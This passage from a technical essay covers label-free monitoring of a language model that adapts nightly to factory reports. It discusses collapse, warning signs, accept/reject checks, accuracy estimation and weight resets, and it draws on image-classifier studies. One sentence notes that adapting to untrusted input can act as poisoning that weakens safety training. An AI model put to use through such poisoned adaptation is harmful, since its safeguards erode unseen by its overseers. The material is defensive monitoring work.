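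| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Joint training gives moderate average gains over training a model on its own votes, but a larger improvement in stability. In one long comparison, the model trained on its own votes eventually collapsed, and the jointly trained models finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500. The extra compute needed to train two models doesn't explain the advantage. When Yang and colleagues trained both models separately on their own votes and then combined their answers, the jointly trained pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

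The benefit seems to come from the two models making errors on different problems. Before training, exactly one of the two was right on 29% to 31% of problems when the models came from different families, compared with 19% to 25% when they came from the same family. Across twelve runs, the gain over self-voting was larger when the two models disagreed more at the end of training.

The negative results don't cover this disagreement because they concern models that reward themselves. But two models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same public text. If both interpret 03/04 as 4 March nine times out of ten, p_A + p_B is only 0.2 on the factory's questions about dates, and joint training would increase both models' confidence in the wrong month.

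## Monitoring and limiting adaptation without labels

If two models both confidently give the wrong month, checks based on agreement or confidence won't catch the error. The factory therefore needs checks that don't depend on the reward, and a way to undo updates that fail them. Most of the evidence about such checks comes from image classifiers that adapt to unlabeled pictures, though a few recent studies test language models.

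### Why the reward cannot be its own alarm

Training pushes the reward up whether or not the model gets better, so a rising reward is weak evidence of improvement. Choosing the update with the highest reward also biases that reward upward. Suppose ten candidate updates are equally good, but their measured rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 nats. On average, the chosen update's reward will be about 31 nats too high. Scoring that update again on different text removes this bias, because the new errors did not affect the choice.

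*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) adapted a classifier to a stream of corrupted images from 100 classes and tried to estimate its accuracy as it changed. Of the adaptation methods in the table, Tent and EATA ruined the classifier, while SAR and CoTTA improved it. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Estimate of accuracy | Tent (failed) | EATA (failed) | SAR (worked) | CoTTA (worked) |
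|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58 | 77 | 24 | 36 |
| Agreement with the model before the latest update | 81 | 94 | 39 | 35 |
| Accuracy on labelled images from before deployment | 11 | 2 | 38 | 46 |
| AETTA | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Tent trains the classifier to be confident, and the classifier's confidence rose as its accuracy fell. Agreement between successive versions of the model was even less useful, because a model barely changes in one step and repeats its mistakes. The labelled images did reveal both failures, but when adaptation worked, accuracy estimates based on them were much too high for the corrupted images.

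AETTA estimates a model's error by randomly switching off parts of the network, measuring the share of predictions that change, and multiplying that share by (E_max/E)³. E is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, and E_max is its maximum. If 10% of predictions change and E is half its maximum, the estimated error is 80%. This correction assumes that a batch contains many classes, so a day when every report is about pump seven could set off a false alarm.

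Lee and colleagues also used the estimate to decide when to restore the original weights. This raised EATA's accuracy by 49 points, whereas a rule that reset the model when its entropy loss fell too low gave no improvement. But resets based on AETTA lowered accuracy by about 5 or 6 points for each of three methods that were working.

### A nightly procedure

The factory could handle each new report as follows:

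1. Screen the text. Accept reports only from known sources, and remove duplicates and machine logs. This catches junk but not a well-written report that names the wrong pump.
2. Score the report before training on it, using the current model, the candidate from the night before and the starting model. This catches updates that harm prediction in general. It misses the loss of a fact that the new report doesn't mention.
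3. Train a new candidate on the report, with a cap on the size of the update. The cap prevents a single destructive step but not slow drift.
4. Run fixed probes on the candidate, including questions about planted facts and older reports. These catch only the kinds of damage that they cover.
5. Accept the candidate if it passes limits set in advance. Otherwise, keep the current model. This blocks visible damage, but it will also reject some good updates.
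6. Save every accepted adapter, together with the report. A saved copy detects nothing, but it makes a late alarm less costly.
7. Audit the decisions when the engineer's questions arrive. This can catch errors that all the earlier steps missed, though only after the model has been in use for months.

Adapting to untrusted input can weaken a model's safety training, as Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*.

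Step 3 caps the change made each night, but the total change also needs a cap. For small changes, the KL divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. After 90 equal updates, the total divergence is 8,100 times that of one update if they all push in the same direction, and about 90 times if their directions are unrelated. A nightly cap of 0.00001 nats per token could therefore allow a total of 0.0009 to 0.081 nats per token.

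### Warning signs

The following measurements are useful only if they are not part of the reward. For example, once training rewarded Ding's transformers for balanced answers, the balance of their answers no longer revealed their failure.

| Sign | How to measure it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the starting model | Average KL divergence on 50 fixed texts | Drift too slow to notice in one update | Whether the change is useful |
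| Answer length | Median tokens per answer to fixed questions | Very short answers, or padding | Wrong answers of normal length |
| Repetition | Share of four-token sequences that occur more than once in an answer | Answers filled with repeated text | Short, fluent errors |
| Variety of outputs | Different answers to questions that should have different answers | The same answer to everything | Varied answers that are all wrong |
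| Accuracy on unrelated tasks | Right answers to about 200 fixed questions | General damage | Errors about the factory's reports |

Variety in a model's predictions has the best evidence behind it. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found an absolute correlation of 0.88 between how heavily a classifier's predictions concentrated on a few classes and its accuracy on a difficult image stream. The paper used a method that clearly collapses, so the correlation would probably be weaker for milder damage.

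The size of the weights is a poor early warning of collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed. The results of He and colleagues suggest that divergence in the model's predictions is more informative, but the right limit on divergence depends on the model.

Ordinary differences in answer length are weak evidence of quality. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tried to predict the quality of chatbot answers in different categories from length alone. For eight of nine models, the correlation with a judge's scores was between −0.14 and 0.40. A sudden change in length on the same fixed questions is better evidence of a problem. The unrelated tasks should be of several kinds, because Saka's fact-writing runs badly damaged performance on school mathematics while barely changing a multiple-choice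 score.

### One decision

Suppose an update on Tuesday's report raises the report's log-likelihood by 410 nats, and the factory set its limits before it saw the results. All the numbers in this example, including the limits, are invented.

| Check | Current model | Candidate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Wednesday's report, nats per token | 2.41 | 2.38 | At most 2.43 | Pass |
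| Divergence from the starting model, nats per token | 0.031 | 0.038 | At most 0.060 | Pass |
| Median answer length, tokens | 46 | 33 | 30 to 70 | Pass |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 2% | 2% | At most 5% | Pass |
| Different answers to 50 questions with 50 different right answers | 41 | 22 | At least 35 | Fail |
| Planted facts recalled, out of 60 | 21 | 20 | At least 17 | Pass |
| Unrelated tasks right, out of 200 | 161 | 153 | At least 150 | Pass |

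The factory should reject this update because the model has started to give the same answer to different questions, even though the likelihood and the score on the next report both improved. The factory can train again on Tuesday's report at half the learning rate and repeat the checks. If the second attempt also fails, it can leave the report out of training and rely on ordinary search to retrieve it.

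The result on unrelated tasks is harder to interpret. Suppose the candidate got 12 questions wrong that the current model got right, and 4 right that the current model got wrong. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable would occur 3.8% of the time. Over 90 nights, this check alone would raise three or four false alarms, which is why the limit is lower than 153.

Using Wednesday's report also delays the decision by a day, during which Tuesday's report can stay in the prompt.

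Running many checks every night makes false alarms more common. If each of the seven checks gave a false alarm on 1% of nights, the factory would reject about six good updates in 90 nights. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a statistical test that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream. The test detects both harmful changes in the data and collapse, and it is not much slower without labels than with them. The delay could still be too long where problems must be caught quickly, and verifying the test's main assumption requires a labelled stream.

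### Estimating accuracy without labels

The factory might also want to estimate what share of questions the model now answers correctly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose the model gets 70% of a set of old, labelled questions right. The factory finds the confidence level that 70% of those answers exceed, say 0.62. If 55% of the model's answers to new questions exceed 0.62, its estimated accuracy on the new questions is 55%.

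This works if the same threshold separates the right share of answers on both sets, even when confidence does not equal the probability of being correct. Garg and colleagues tested the method on fixed models. The table shows the average error in points.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or differently styled photographs and drawings | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
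| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Animals of kinds absent from training | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a factory that buys a new type of pump. An error of 11 or 18 points is far too large for choosing between two updates, although the method could still detect a complete collapse.

Agreement between separately trained models can work better than the last column suggests. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compared how often pairs of models agree on old and new data, and found that when accuracy on the two datasets follows a straight line across models, agreement follows nearly the same line. As a simplified example, suppose pairs that agree on 80% of old questions agree on 60% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of old questions agree on 75% of new ones. The line is then new = 1.5 × old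 − 60, so a model with 84% accuracy on the old questions should score about 66% on the new ones.

The models have to make sufficiently different mistakes, so ninety nightly copies of the factory's model would not make a suitable group. Language models fine-tuned from the same starting weights may also be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the only change to fine-tuning that reliably solved this problem was starting the final layer from different random weights. Combining models with different original training data could also work.

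Memoli Buffa and Del Corro provide the most direct test on language models. They recorded the entropy of the next-token probabilities throughout each answer and used these records to train a small classifier to predict whether the answer was right. For nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, they trained the classifier on one easy and one hard mathematics benchmark, then used it to estimate accuracy on eight other mathematics and science benchmarks. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 points. Thresholded confidence did at least as well overall, and its best version had a median error of 8 points.

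The choice of labelled questions mattered more than the choice of classifier. With one labelled benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four it was 6 to 16. Very easy or very hard training sets gave worse estimates, so the factory should calibrate its monitor on old questions of varied difficulty.

The Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimates succeeded on mathematics but did not consistently succeed on open-ended chat, where another language model judged the answers. They followed the judge's scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, but correlations for the other five ranged from −0.22 to 0.54. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar instability in the link between token probability and agreement. A correction fitted to token probabilities on some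 mathematics data made confidence less accurate on other mathematics data.

None of these language-model tests updated the model while monitoring it. Training on confidence would directly change the quantity the monitor uses, so I expect larger errors then.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose the factory's model reads 03/04 as 4 March, and a supplier sends reports full of such dates. The model is right if the supplier writes the month first and wrong if the supplier writes the day first. The text, the answers and the model's confidence are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate of the model's accuracy, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one case.

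Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the old labeled data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs unless some assumption fixes how the right answers depend on them. One common assumption is that the same input always has the same probability of each answer. Another is that each class keeps the same mix of inputs while the classes become more or less common. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same unlabeled data fit both assumptions, but the two assumptions imply different error rates.

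The estimates can still be useful, since many real changes in data are fairly mild, but a good record on past changes doesn't guarantee that the next estimate will be accurate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even rise while predictions are consistently wrong. The factory can reduce the risk by asking suppliers which date formats they use, since no amount of unlabeled text could settle that.

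### Evidence from long image streams

Errors can build up too slowly for a short trial to reveal them. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually changes into another, such as blur into noise. All but one of the published adaptation methods they tested eventually did worse than the same classifier without adaptation. The table compares average accuracy on an earlier benchmark of 750,000 images with accuracy on their medium-difficulty streams.

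| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA performed very well on the shorter benchmark but was almost useless on the longer one. EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights, avoided this failure. But with a different type of network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% of the unadapted network.

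RDumb runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. It works because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption within about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it rose. The interval made little difference in a separate test, where accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

Later work has challenged resetting the model on a fixed schedule. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval will vary. Lim and colleagues also found that periodic resets lowered the accuracy of one strong method from 16.5% to 16.0% on a difficult stream where corruptions lasted for unpredictable periods.

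Their alternative resets the model only when its predictions become more concentrated than their recent average, starting with the layers closest to the output. On the most difficult streams, ETA averaged 0.3% alone, 9.8% with periodic resets and 17.1% with selective resets. Selective resets also did better than periodic ones with every other method they tried.

Whether a method beats RDumb depends heavily on how the two are compared. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat periodic resets of another method, RoTTA, at every reset frequency tested. When Lim and colleagues instead applied periodic resets to ETA and used the longer streams, the resets averaged 32.9% and PeTTA 21.8%.

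Text models show a similar decline. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested continual adaptation on question answering and sentiment analysis, and all the existing methods it compared got worse as the subject of the text kept changing. The paper's new method was more stable. It discards predictions that vary too much when parts of the network are switched off, and repeatedly restores a random part of the weights.

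### What a reset costs

Even for image classifiers, resets often lower accuracy in the short term. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on the most difficult streams. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, while the rest raised it by an average of 4.32. By these figures, the average reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points, although the model would have collapsed without any resets. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, compared with 32 for the selective method.

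The factory's model might never recover what a reset erases. Maharana and colleagues worry mainly about a classifier losing the abilities it had before deployment, which a reset fully restores, but the engineer needs what the model learned afterwards. A classifier can adapt again from new images in its stream, whereas the report about pump seven's new seal arrives only once. If the factory restored the original weights every 30 days, the model would retain at most the last 30 reports.

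A better approach is to return to the last good copy and train again on the reports since then. Subtracting only the bad adapter would not be enough, because the training program computed all the later ones with it in place. The factory therefore needs to keep both the copies and the reports. An adapter for 200 matrices of the size described earlier takes about 26 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so 90 of them need about 2.4 gigabytes.

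The last copy saved before an alarm may already be damaged. Lim and colleagues' method pulls the model towards an average of its earlier adapted weights. When they delayed resets, so that the average included weights from after the usual reset point, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% of a model that never reset. The factory should therefore run its probes on older copies too. If the damage persists once it starts, a binary search will find the first damaged copy among 90 in about seven tests.

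False alarms also matter more for the factory than for an image classifier. Lim and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold improved accuracy in one experiment, even though it caused more unnecessary resets. That makes sense when the model can quickly relearn what it needs. The factory can be strict about rejecting a single new update, but it should have stronger evidence before restoring a month-old copy of the model.

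### When the late scores arrive

After three months, the engineer's questions provide the first direct test of all these decisions. The factory should use the questions to test the current model, the original model and several saved copies, and check whether the warning signs appeared before accuracy fell. It can also add the results to the data used to build any index that predicts late scores.

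Even a few graded answers can correct a label-free estimate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference as a method that learns such a correction and gives an unbiased result. Suppose the monitor estimates that 72% of 1,000 answers are right. The engineer grades a random 50 of them and finds 29 right. The monitor had marked those 29 and six others as right, so it overestimated accuracy on the sample by 12 points, and the corrected estimate is 60%. Its standard error is about 5 points, compared with 7 when using the 50 graded answers alone. If the monitor had made many errors in both directions, the corrected estimate would have been little or no more precise than one from the graded answers alone.

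The factory should also save some of the rejected updates and test them in the same way. If it tests only the updates it accepted, it can discover that its limits were too loose but not that they were too strict.
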